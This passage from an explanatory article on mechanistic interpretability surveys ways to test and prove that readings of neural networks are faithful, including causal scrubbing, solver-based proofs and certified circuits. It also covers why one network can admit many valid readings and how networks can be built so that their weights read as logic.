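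The other experiment concerned induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B the next time A appears. The standard explanation recovered only 35% of the performance of a two-layer model. The researchers then expanded the reading to include more routes through the network, such as comparisons of three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one, which raised the score to 86%.

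Causal scrubbing, like resampling, can't distinguish between readings that agree on all the data. Without (1,1) in the data, "at least one" and "exactly one" are true on the same inputs, so no permitted swap can show which of them the OR unit detects. A false reading can also score well if it leaves out parts of the network that suppress a rule where the rule fails. On data where the rule works, those parts only hurt performance, so scrubbing them can improve it and hide other omissions. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the reading wherever that would change the score most.

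Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the group to stop working on interpretability. He thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size and that doing so was infeasible. The induction result partly supports him because a widely accepted explanation did badly, but the researchers also used the test to find a much better one.

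### Proving that two outputs always match

A proof of equivalence covers every input in a stated domain. Instead of trying inputs one by one, a program called a solver can look for an x that satisfies

R(x) ≠ N(x)

If it proves that no such x exists, the reading and the network agree on every input in the domain. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, which is (1,1) for the OR reading. If the domain leaves out (1,1), the proof succeeds. Even a proof over all inputs doesn't establish that the reading matches the network's intermediate steps. The network that finds the larger number is an example.

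Somani used a solver to check a short program that matched a circuit for quotation marks on every example in a dataset. The solver worked on a small network fitted to imitate the circuit, and it found an input, `!"!`, on which the program chose a double quotation mark and the network chose a single one. The circuit itself also chose a single mark on this input.

In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, Somani proved four properties of circuits for closing quotation marks and brackets, each over 128 inputs. Each circuit gives the same answers as a simple program, and irrelevant changes to the input do not change its answers. Removing any connection changes at least one answer, while small changes to the final activations change none. The proof that every connection is needed provides information about the mechanism that equivalence to the program alone does not.

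For the model the size of GPT-2, Somani could not encode the original circuits in a form the solver could handle. Somani instead removed the model's normalization steps, replaced attention heads with short programs and adjusted only those heads' remaining weights. The final circuit has three connections, and proving all four properties over 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds. These proofs apply to the rebuilt model and do not show that the original attention heads worked the same way.

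### Guarantees for task circuits

Hadad and colleagues prove that a task circuit stays close to the full network over a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. Let N(x) be the full network's output and C(x | a) the circuit's output when the removed parts have values a. The two guarantees are:

- Input robustness: |C(z | a) − N(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region, with a fixed.
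- Patching robustness: |C(x | a) − N(x)| ≤ δ for each chosen input x and every set of values a that the removed parts can take on inputs in the region.

Here δ is the permitted difference, and the bars denote the distance between outputs. To check input robustness, the researchers join the circuit and the network into one network with a shared input and run an existing verification program on it. To check patching robustness, they give the circuit and the network separate inputs and use values from the full network for the circuit's removed parts.

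They tested this on small vision networks. The table shows how many circuits found by ordinary methods met the guarantees.

| Images | Input robustness, circuits found by sampling | Patching robustness, zero ablation | Patching robustness, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
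| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

Every circuit found with the verification program met its guarantee, and these circuits were about the same size as the sampled ones. For CIFAR-10, input-robust circuits had 19 filters on average, compared with 16 for sampled circuits. But each input-robust circuit took about 50 minutes to find, while a sampled one took a fraction of a second.

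In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) handled larger models by proving narrower claims. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and focused on two attention heads that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words. For each of 60 sentences, they tried to prove that a head would keep attending most to the same word under any small enough change to the numbers that represent the words. At the smallest size of change they report, they succeeded for all 60 sentences with one head but for only one sentence with the other.

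This separates two heads that had received the same label. However, even the changes that are two to four times larger are only about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the guarantees don't cover replacing a single word. Zhang and colleagues also certified 41% of cases in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. The results for the deeper layers are weaker than those for the first layer because the calculation there uses a sampled estimate of the error with a safety margin.

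*BlockCert* (2025) proposes certificates for individual blocks of a transformer. Each certificate would record what researchers had extracted and how closely it matched the original on particular data, and a third party could check the certificate automatically.

### Turning a reading into a proof

A faithful reading should make it easier to prove that a network performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, whose task was to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend far more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy whatever they attend to.

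The researchers used this reading to calculate a minimum accuracy for each network. They assumed the worst possible value for anything the reading left unexplained, which amounts to an adversarial ablation. The table compares three of their 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Calculations | Proven minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million sequences | About 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
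| Use the separate routes through the network | About 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention to larger numbers | About 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The last two proofs are much shorter, but they lose some accuracy because the reading isn't perfect. When proofs relied on attention following a single pattern, the minimum they proved tended to be higher for networks that fitted that pattern more closely. So for proofs of the same length, a better bound is some evidence of a more faithful reading.

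The method works poorly when several small errors combine. Gross and colleagues could approximate the combined attention matrix well, but approximating each of the four matrices that make it up separately gave a useless bound. They had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, although they mostly did not. A low bound can therefore mean that the reading is wrong, or only that nobody knows how to prove that its errors stay small.

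*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, which describes activations in many layers with one shared set of features. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, this produced a meaningful bound for a single layer but not for the whole model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that methods for proving accuracy or verifying circuits still work only on small models and do not identify a unique correct circuit.

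### What each test can detect

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on chosen data | Wrong outputs on those inputs | Wrong mechanisms, and errors on inputs outside the data |
| Agreement on new kinds of input | A rule that holds only on the original data | Wrong mechanisms with the right outputs |
| Sufficiency under zero, mean or resampling ablation | Important parts that the reading leaves out | Parts that cancel out, or whose replacement value is the one they already had |
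| Necessity under ablation | Parts that the reading includes but the output does not need | Parts that do the work but have a backup |
| Adversarial ablation | Hidden reliance on removed parts, including parts that cancel out | Wrong meanings for the parts that remain |
| Interchange interventions | Parts that do not carry the meaning given to them | Errors in swaps that nobody tried, and rival readings that score equally well |
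| Causal scrubbing | Relevant information that the reading leaves out | Differences between features that always occur together in the data, and some omitted parts that suppress others |
| Proof of equivalence | Any difference in output within the stated domain | Wrong mechanisms with the right outputs, and anything outside the domain |
| Proof of accuracy from a reading | Readings too weak to support a good bound | Whether a poor bound comes from a wrong reading or from worst-case assumptions |

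## Can the same weights support several different readings?

Two readings can pass the same test, as the OR and XOR readings did on data without (1,1), but a better test may distinguish them. Sometimes many readings pass every test researchers apply. Conversely, different weights can compute the same function, and these cases show which properties of the weights can support a reading.

### Different weights, same function

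Two ReLU units are enough to compute XOR. The first outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the second outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the network's output is the first minus twice the second. If both inputs are true, the units output 2 and 1, so the result is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. If only one is true, they output 1 and 0, so the result is 1.

| Network | Top unit: incoming weights, bias, outgoing weight | Bottom unit: incoming weights, bias, outgoing weight |
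|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 1, 0, 1 | 1 and 1, −1, −2 |
| Units swapped | 1 and 1, −1, −2 | 1 and 1, 0, 1 |
| Bottom unit rescaled | 1 and 1, 0, 1 | 2 and 2, −2, −1 |

All three networks give the same output on every input, including inputs other than 0 and 1. Swapping the units only changes the order in which the network adds two terms. In the last row, doubling the bottom unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, because ReLU(2z) = 2 × ReLU(z). Halving its outgoing weight cancels this out.

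A layer of d hidden neurons has d! possible orders and one free scaling factor per neuron, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). The 16 hidden neurons that Adler and colleagues studied could therefore appear in about 21 trillion orders. Reordering leaves the network's output unchanged with any activation function, but rescaling changes it with sigmoid or tanh, because their outputs do not double when their inputs do.

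The size of a single weight therefore means little in a ReLU network. The bottom unit's outgoing weight is −2 in the first row and −1 in the last, but the unit contributes the same amount in both. Rescaling preserves the sign of each weight, the ratios among a unit's incoming weights, and the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight (here, 1 × −2 = 2 × −1).

Rescaling a neuron can mislead methods that compare weight sizes across neurons. In the made-up network for (p AND q) OR (r AND s), the absolute values in the columns for p and r have a correlation of −1. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100, the correlation rises above 0.99 without changing the function. The columns for p and q still match perfectly, but partners in a trained network match only approximately, so the algorithm could pair the wrong variables. Setting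 the smallest weights to zero is unreliable for a similar reason, since rescaling changes which weights are smallest. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore normalizes the weights before comparing networks.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2019) showed that a network's outputs are often enough to recover all its weights, apart from the order and scale of its neurons. Some networks have other weights that can change without affecting the outputs. For instance, a neuron that never fires can have any outgoing weight. A network with random weights has some chance of having this extra freedom and, as *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proved, some chance of not having it.

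Reordering and rescaling a network's units does not necessarily change their interpretation. In all three rows of the table, one unit counts the true inputs and the other corrects the count when both inputs are true.

### One XOR network, thousands of readings

Méloux and colleagues asked whether a single set of weights can have more than one valid reading. They trained a network to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The network was small enough for them to try every possible task circuit.

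Their first method starts from task circuits:

1. List every sub-network that connects the inputs to the output. Delete everything else, and keep the sub-network if it still computes XOR perfectly on the validation data.
2. Work forward from the inputs. For each neuron, find its activation for every possible combination of values of the neurons that feed it.
3. Choose a cutoff that divides these activations into 0s and 1s. This makes the neuron a logic gate.
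4. If several cutoffs work, keep a separate reading for each. If none works, abandon the reading.

A reading must be consistent, meaning that applying the gate to the 0s and 1s of the earlier neurons gives the same result as running the neuron and then applying the cutoff. This leaves the reader a lot of choice. For example, if a ReLU neuron outputs x₁ + x₂, the reader can treat it as an OR gate with a cutoff of 0.5 or an AND gate with a cutoff of 1.5.

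This method found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The other method starts from an algorithm, in this case a formula for XOR, and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. A mapping between the formula and the neurons is valid if its interchange intervention accuracy is 100% for every intermediate result. The researchers tried two formulas on this network and found at least one valid mapping for each, with 159 in total.

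For another XOR network of the same size, the researchers listed all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth. Only four had valid mappings:

| Formula | Valid mappings |
|---|---|
| NOT (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₂) | 2 |
| NOT [(x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT (x₁ OR x₂)] | 2 |
| NOT [(x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT (x₁ OR x₂)] AND (x₁ OR x₂) | 4 |
| NOT {[(x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT (x₁ OR x₂)] OR NOT (x₁ OR x₂)} | 4 |

These readings are more alike than their number suggests. De Morgan's law turns the first formula into the second, and the other two formulas compute XOR and then add a redundant step. All 12 mappings use the same first-layer neuron to detect whether both inputs are true, and one or both of the other two first-layer neurons to detect whether at least one input is true. The mappings differ in which of those two neurons they use and in whether a particular second-layer neuron holds an intermediate result.

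When Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits first, they found 59 perfect circuits in the same network and 114,230 readings. They list all 24 readings of one circuit, which has two neurons in each hidden layer. In half of these readings, the first neuron is a NAND gate (NOT AND) and the second is a NOR gate (NOT OR), and in the other half the gates are swapped. Both neurons are most active when neither input is true and least active when both are, so either neuron can be read as NAND with a low cutoff or as NOR with a high one.

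Some of the 24 readings differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron. Four of them describe the output as "a implies b", "NOT a", "b", and "b AND NOT a", where a and b are the neurons in the second hidden layer. In these readings a and b always have opposite values, so the four gates differ only on combinations that never occur. But the readings predict different results if the neurons are edited. Changing b alone would flip the answer under "b" but have no effect under "NOT a".

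The median number of readings grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, it rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from formulas. No network had exactly one reading by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping by the second. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. Training to a smaller error made little difference. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several readings.

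### Larger networks

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for alternatives to the ones they find. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives in three models of roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asked only for the first step, in this example the main character. This usually made the model prefer the first-step answer, such as "Simba".

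Yavuz then tried overwriting all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Overwriting the whole group had changed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. This pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

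Different circuits may do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, circuits found with different inputs had different structures but were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when searching for a circuit, and got circuits that were not interchangeable. This second finding is more worrying because it means the result depends partly on the researcher.

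### Matching any algorithm to any network

In larger networks, a variable in an algorithm may correspond to a pattern across many neurons. To test this, researchers convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap values between two inputs, and convert the results back. The conversion, called an alignment map, must be reversible. Most researchers use a rotation, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones.

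Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
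- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The map can act roughly as a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so the map can assign them whatever values the algorithm's variables would have on that input. After a swap, it can convert the new combination of values into activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that, under this reading, happens in the network.

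The second assumption excludes some simple logic circuits. In the XOR network made of threshold units, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) give the same values for the OR and AND units. Those values don't determine which input was true, so the theorem doesn't apply to this network. Sutter and colleagues prove that the assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore numerical rounding.

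The experiments went further than the theorem. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the answer accordingly. With a flexible enough map, even models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, scored 100% on interchange interventions. When the map was limited to a rotation, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score.

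Flexible maps sometimes failed. In another experiment, they scored about 50% on an algorithm that had to store one of the inputs exactly, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough. They also scored low when the language models were tested on names the map had not been trained on.

### Does a rock implement every program?

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. For example, a rock's exact physical state is always changing, so we can name its states in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 s₁ to s₇. If A means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, just like a machine that alternates between two states. John Searle made a similar argument that a wall could implement the word processor WordStar.

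Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that matching one run of an automaton is not enough to implement it. The rock would have to move from state A to state B whenever it was in A, even if its surroundings had been different, and also match transitions that never came up during that run. But he then showed that, for a machine without inputs, an object containing a reliable clock and a dial can meet both requirements. For a machine with inputs, any object that behaves correctly and records every input can meet them.

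Chalmers therefore added a stronger requirement. The machine's state must have several components, each located in a separate part of the object, and the right transitions must follow from every combination of their values. A false implementation is still possible in theory, but it must grow at every step. With three components, it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

Bishop (2002) defends a weaker form of Putnam's claim in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, arguing that every open physical system implements the trace of a given automaton over a limited period. This leaves Chalmers's main point intact, because a trace records only the states on one run.

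Interchange interventions test what would happen if a variable had a different value, so they already meet the demand for more than one run. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger argument of Putnam's kind. Requiring separate parts protected against such arguments, but an unrestricted map removes that protection. Chalmers had warned that the extra structure disappears if an arbitrary mapping of the whole object can determine each part.

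### Choosing between readings

One response is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest using only linear maps if we have reason to think that a network stores a variable as a weighted sum of activations. But some networks store information in other ways, and we often don't know in advance how a given network stores it.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. In its hypothetical example, a neuron added to a language model registers whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. Its value is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Another value, −1 for singular and 1 for plural, determines whether the next word is "is" or "are". For "The man next to the counter", the two values are −3 and −1. If a map adds them, replacing their sum with the one for "The woman next to the counter" raises both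 values by 3. The second becomes 2, so the model writes "are", which makes it look as though gender controls the verb.

Inspecting the weights would reveal this mistake immediately, because the gender neuron isn't connected to anything later in the model, but real models rarely have such cleanly disconnected parts. The researchers found misleading features of this kind in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

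Another response is to prefer the shortest reading. This would remove the redundant steps in two of the four XOR formulas, but it can't settle every case. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two neurons, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is A OR B. Either neuron is enough if we set the other to 0, so there are two equally short readings. Any rule that treats A and B alike can't separate the two readings.

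Stronger interventions do settle this example. If X is 0 and we set B to 1, the full network outputs 1. A circuit that keeps only A still outputs 0, and the same test with A rules out the circuit that keeps only B. Only the circuit with both neurons passes both tests, even though it isn't the shortest. The drawback, as with adversarial ablation, is that a reading might fail only on combinations that the network would never produce by itself.

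Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several readings. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Readings at different levels of detail don't have to compete either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so a summary of the circuit can never be its only interpretation.

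Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. But they deny that every match is a good explanation, because we usually want to know what a network will do on new inputs or after more training. By this standard, the maps that scored perfectly on familiar names but failed on new ones were poor explanations. For the XOR readings, the same standard allows us to keep both formulas that De Morgan's law connects, since they make the same predictions when they use the same neurons. We can't keep both "NOT a" and "b" as descriptions of the output neuron, because changing b alone would show that one of them is wrong.

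## Can a network be built so that its weights are logic?

McCulloch and Pitts chose the purpose of every connection before they wired a net, so they knew what logic it computed. Modern researchers would like to know this too, without writing all the logic themselves. They let data set the weights but restrict the form that the weights or units can take, so that they can read the trained network as logic without having to search for an interpretation.

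### Weights built from concepts

Blazek and Lin (2020), in *A neural network model of perception and reasoning*, introduced essence neural networks. The name comes from Aristotle's idea that we define a thing by what separates it from similar things. The weights come mainly from support vector machines, which find the boundary that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin. The method has five steps:

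1. Divide the training examples of each class into groups of similar examples, called subconcepts. The digit 7 might have one group with a crossbar and one without.
2. For each pair of subconcepts from different classes, find the boundary between them. Its coefficients become the weights and bias of a "differentia" neuron.
3. Remove the differentia neurons that contribute least.
4. For each subconcept, find a boundary that separates it from the other classes, using the outputs of the differentia neurons. This gives a subconcept neuron.
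5. Connect the subconcept neurons to the output for their class.

To apply these steps to XOR, we treat each of the four inputs as its own subconcept. The widest-margin boundary between (0,1) and (0,0) is x₂ = 0.5, so the differentia neuron that separates them ignores x₁ and fires when x₂ is true. The neuron that separates (0,1) from (1,1) fires when x₁ is false. Both neurons fire for (0,1), but only one fires for (0,0) or (1,1), so the subconcept neuron for (0,1) becomes an AND gate. The same steps for (1,0) complete the formula (NOT x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₂).

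In *Explainable neural networks that simulate reasoning*, Blazek and Lin (2021) call their training algorithm non-gradient-based, but the 2020 version uses gradient descent to refine the last layer when the outputs need to be useful probabilities. For logical tasks, they multiply the weights by a large number so that each sigmoid neuron outputs 0 or 1, or 0.5 in a tie.

One such network learned all 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, with only four neurons in each of its two middle layers. Blazek and Lin translated it directly into a logic circuit. An ordinary network of the same size also got every answer right, but its weights had no regular pattern. The 64 training examples covered the complete truth tables, so the experiment did not test either network on new inputs.

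They also compared the two kinds of network on images. Some of the networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) had convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights across the whole image.

| Task | Training images | Error, ordinary network | Error, essence network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a filled rectangle horizontal or vertical? | 50,000 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| Is a shape convex? | 50,000 | 7.06% | 6.93% |
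| Digits, no convolution | 60,000 | 1.62% | 2.73% |
| Digits, small convolutional layers | 60,000 | 1.03% | 2.35% |
| Digits, larger convolutional layers | 60,000 | 0.93% | 0.86% |
| Orientation of diagonal lines | 56 | 31.7% | 0% |
| Orientation of box outlines | 56 | 32.8% | 0% |

The training set contained none of the diagonals or boxes in the last two rows of the table. Each of its 56 images had a single white stripe along one of 28 rows or 28 columns. The network has 28 × 28 = 784 differentia neurons, one for each pairing of a row with a column, and each neuron checks whether its row has more white pixels than its column. A shallow diagonal 20 pixels wide and 5 tall puts four white pixels in each row it crosses but only one in each column, so each of those rows has more white pixels than any column.

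Gradient descent seems unlikely to find this solution. Blazek and Lin added random noise to the finished weights and continued ordinary training. Once the noise exceeded about 1% of the average weight, training no longer produced a network that was perfect on diagonals. For box outlines, the limit was about 3%.

The digit networks are harder to read. In The Gradient's *How Aristotle is Fixing Deep Learning's Flaws*, Blazek describes the output of a differentia neuron as a proposition, "the input is more like concept A than B". This identifies which examples the neuron separates, but a person still has to work out from 784 weights which strokes distinguish A from B. Some evidence suggests that the parts have their intended roles. When Blazek and Lin deleted subconcept neurons one after another, the network lost its accuracy on one digit after another, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell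 haphazardly.

### From weights to code

Even the orientation network has too many weights to read one by one. Its first layer has 784 × 784 = 614,656 possible connections. But all 784 neurons make the same kind of comparison, so two nested loops over the rows and columns can replace them. *Deep Distilling* (Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin, 2021) automated this translation with a program that turns the weights of an essence network into equivalent code, which is usually orders of magnitude shorter than the network.

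The public code, *Deep distilling* by pauljblazek, sorts neurons into groups with related connection patterns. It checks for many kinds of pattern, chooses a loop that fits each group, and writes the connections as statements inside the loop. Lin stresses in *Distilling generalizable rules from data using Essence Neural Networks* that the method does not search through libraries of logical functions. But it relies on a catalogue of connection patterns, so weights without these patterns would presumably produce much longer code.

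One example of the translation uses cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule set is a list of eight bits, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rule sets. UT Southwestern's *UTSW team's new AI method may lead to 'automated scientists'* (2024) reports that deep distilling was given examples from only 16 rule sets and produced a single algorithm that was correct for all 256.

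An algorithm that covers every rule set has to take the rule set as an input. If the three cells are a, b and c, and the rule bits are r₀ to r₇, the next value is the rule bit in position 4a + 2b + c. For the rule set Rule 110, the bits from r₇ down to r₀ are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The cells 1, 0, 1 give position 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, and r₅ is 1, so the next value is 1.

We could also build this by hand from eight threshold units and an OR gate. The unit for position 5 fires when

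a − b + c + r₅ ≥ 3

which requires a, c and r₅ to be true and b to be false. The other seven units follow the same plan, with signs given by the binary digits of their positions. A reader who went through them one at a time would end up with a long formula. Once somebody notices that the signs count upwards in binary, the whole network becomes a single instruction to look up one bit. The 16 training rule sets supply only 128 of the 2,048 combinations of rule set and cells, so getting the rest right is good evidence that the method found this regularity.

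Ordinary training may fail to find a short, readable solution even when one exists. In Conway's Game of Life, a cell on a grid is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, or if it is alive itself and exactly two are. If c is the cell's value (1 if alive, 0 if dead) and n is the number of living neighbours, the cell is alive at the next step exactly when 2n + c is 5, 6 or 7. Three threshold units can compute this rule. The first fires when 2n + c is at least 5, the second fires when it is at least 8, and the third fires when the first does and the second does not. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) trained networks on the outcome of one or more steps. According to *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* (2020), those networks learned the rule reliably only for a single step.

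On harder problems, the distilled code may do no better than a simple rule of thumb. Blazek and Lin trained an essence network to plan routes between ten cities, using 90 examples in which only one city was left to visit. On 5,000 full maps, the network always went to the nearest unvisited city. An ordinary network's routes were longer by an average of 2.04 times the width of the map.

### Learning which gate to use

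Differentiable logic gate networks, which Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, use gradient descent but replace weighted sums with gates. Each unit has two inputs, A and B, and has to learn which of the 16 Boolean functions to compute. Gradient descent makes small changes, so it can't switch directly from OR to AND. During training, each gate is therefore a formula that also works for values between 0 and 1. Yue and Jha (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, list all 16, including:

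- A AND B = AB
- A OR B = A + B − AB
- A XOR B = A + B − 2AB
- NOT A = 1 − A

Each unit has a weight for each of the 16 gates. Its output is a weighted average of the gates' formulas, where the share of a gate with weight w is eʷ divided by the sum of eʷ over all the gates. The table shows a unit learning AND, with every other gate's weight fixed at 0.

| A | B | AND weight 0 | AND weight 3 | AND weight 8 | After training |
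|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.997 | 1 |

After training, the unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight of the 16. This hardly changes the output when one gate dominates, as in the fifth column. But suppose the weights are 40% for AND, 30% for OR and 30% for XOR. The unit's outputs for the four rows are then 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, which round to OR. Keeping only AND, the gate with the largest weight, gives the opposite answer in the two middle rows.

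The mixture can also hide which gate will remain. Half AND and half OR gives (A + B)/2, and so does half "copy A" and half "copy B". Two units can therefore behave almost identically during training and then become different gates. Yue and Jha say the loss from hardening each mixture into a single gate is typically small compared with the errors a network makes on new data, because most units settle on one gate. In some cases hardening improved performance on new data.

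Yue and Jha's networks also learn their wiring. Training alternates between choosing the gates and choosing the connections, keeping the other fixed each time. The first layer turns measurements into true-or-false conditions, and the last layer counts how many of the final gates support each class. The explanation for a decision is therefore a tally of rules, and a reader may have to consider many of them if the count is close. On 20 classification tasks, the networks' accuracy was comparable to or better than that of ordinary networks, and they used up to a thousand times fewer gate-level operations.

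The first column of outputs in the table shows one reason these networks are hard to train. With equal weights, a unit outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs are, so changing an earlier unit has no effect on its output, and the gradient it passes back to that earlier unit is zero. Petersen and colleagues later reduced this problem by starting each unit close to "copy A".

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, are less positive about the accuracy of logic networks than the 2024 paper. They point out that these networks trail ordinary ones on several of that paper's datasets, and that making them larger does not reliably close the gap. They therefore train a logic network partly on the probabilities that an ordinary network, the teacher, gives to each class, which contain more information than the correct label alone. This improved accuracy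 on 20 datasets by varying amounts, up to 15%, and some logic networks were more accurate than their teachers. The method produces a readable logic network but leaves the teacher's weights as hard to read as before, which is also a concern when researchers convert trained networks into logic.

In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues at Google (2025) used the same kind of gates to learn rules for cellular automata, including the Game of Life and rules that generate a chosen pattern. Each cell holds several bits, which a learned circuit updates. The gates are soft during training and binary afterwards.

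### Weights limited to rules

Another approach keeps one weight per connection but limits its range. In 2024, Ragno and colleagues proposed TELL, short for "transparent explainable logic layer", which allows only positive weights. Turning on an input then never turns a unit off, so a reader can describe the unit by listing the smallest sets of inputs that reach its threshold.

In the single-unit hollyhock classifier, the smallest sets are {foliage, leaves} and {foliage, flowers, stem}. Joining them with OR gives the complete rule.

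Ragno and colleagues reported that TELL classified about as accurately as other logic-based layers and that its rules agreed better with the model's outputs. TELL also learns cutoffs for real-valued inputs. But positive weights don't guarantee a short list of the smallest input sets that make a unit fire. A unit that fires when at least 10 of 20 inputs are true has 184,756 such sets.

Neural logic networks give each weight a meaning from the start. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which every unit is an AND or an OR, with weights from −1 to 1. In an AND unit, a positive weight is the probability that the input must be true, and the size of a negative weight is the probability that it must be false. Inputs with a weight of 0 don't matter. The network also includes a bias to account for relevant facts that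 are missing from the data.

If we leave out the bias, an AND unit multiplies one factor for each input x. The factor is 1 − w(1 − x) for a positive weight w, and 1 − |w|x for a negative one. Suppose a unit for "a ball that is not green" has learned weights of 0.9 for "ball", −0.8 for "green" and 0.1 for "heavy":

- A light ball that isn't green gives 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.
- A light green ball gives 1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

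Rounding the weights to 1, −1 and 0 changes these outputs to 1 and 0 and turns the unit into the formula "ball AND NOT green". Rounding is riskier when a unit has many small weights. If ten irrelevant properties each had a weight of 0.1 and were all absent, they would reduce the output from 1 to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Rounding their weights to 0 would return the output to 1.

Perreault and colleagues trained a network to tell from finished tic-tac-toe boards whether X had won, and it recovered the rules of the game exactly. An earlier design, the Rule-based Representation Learner, also has AND and OR units but combines them in a final layer of ordinary weights, and it spread the rules over many units. So a few unrestricted weights at the end can make a network's logic hard to read. The new networks also learned sparser rules than the earlier design on tables of data, including some from medicine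 and industry. They improved on previous methods at recovering Boolean networks from data.

Readers still have to know the convention for what a weight means. Perreault and colleagues mention an AND unit from 1993 in which a weight of 0 included an input and a weight of 1 excluded it.

### Networks compiled from a program

A programmer can also write the algorithm first and have a compiler produce the weights. RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021, is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to what transformer layers can do. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights without training.

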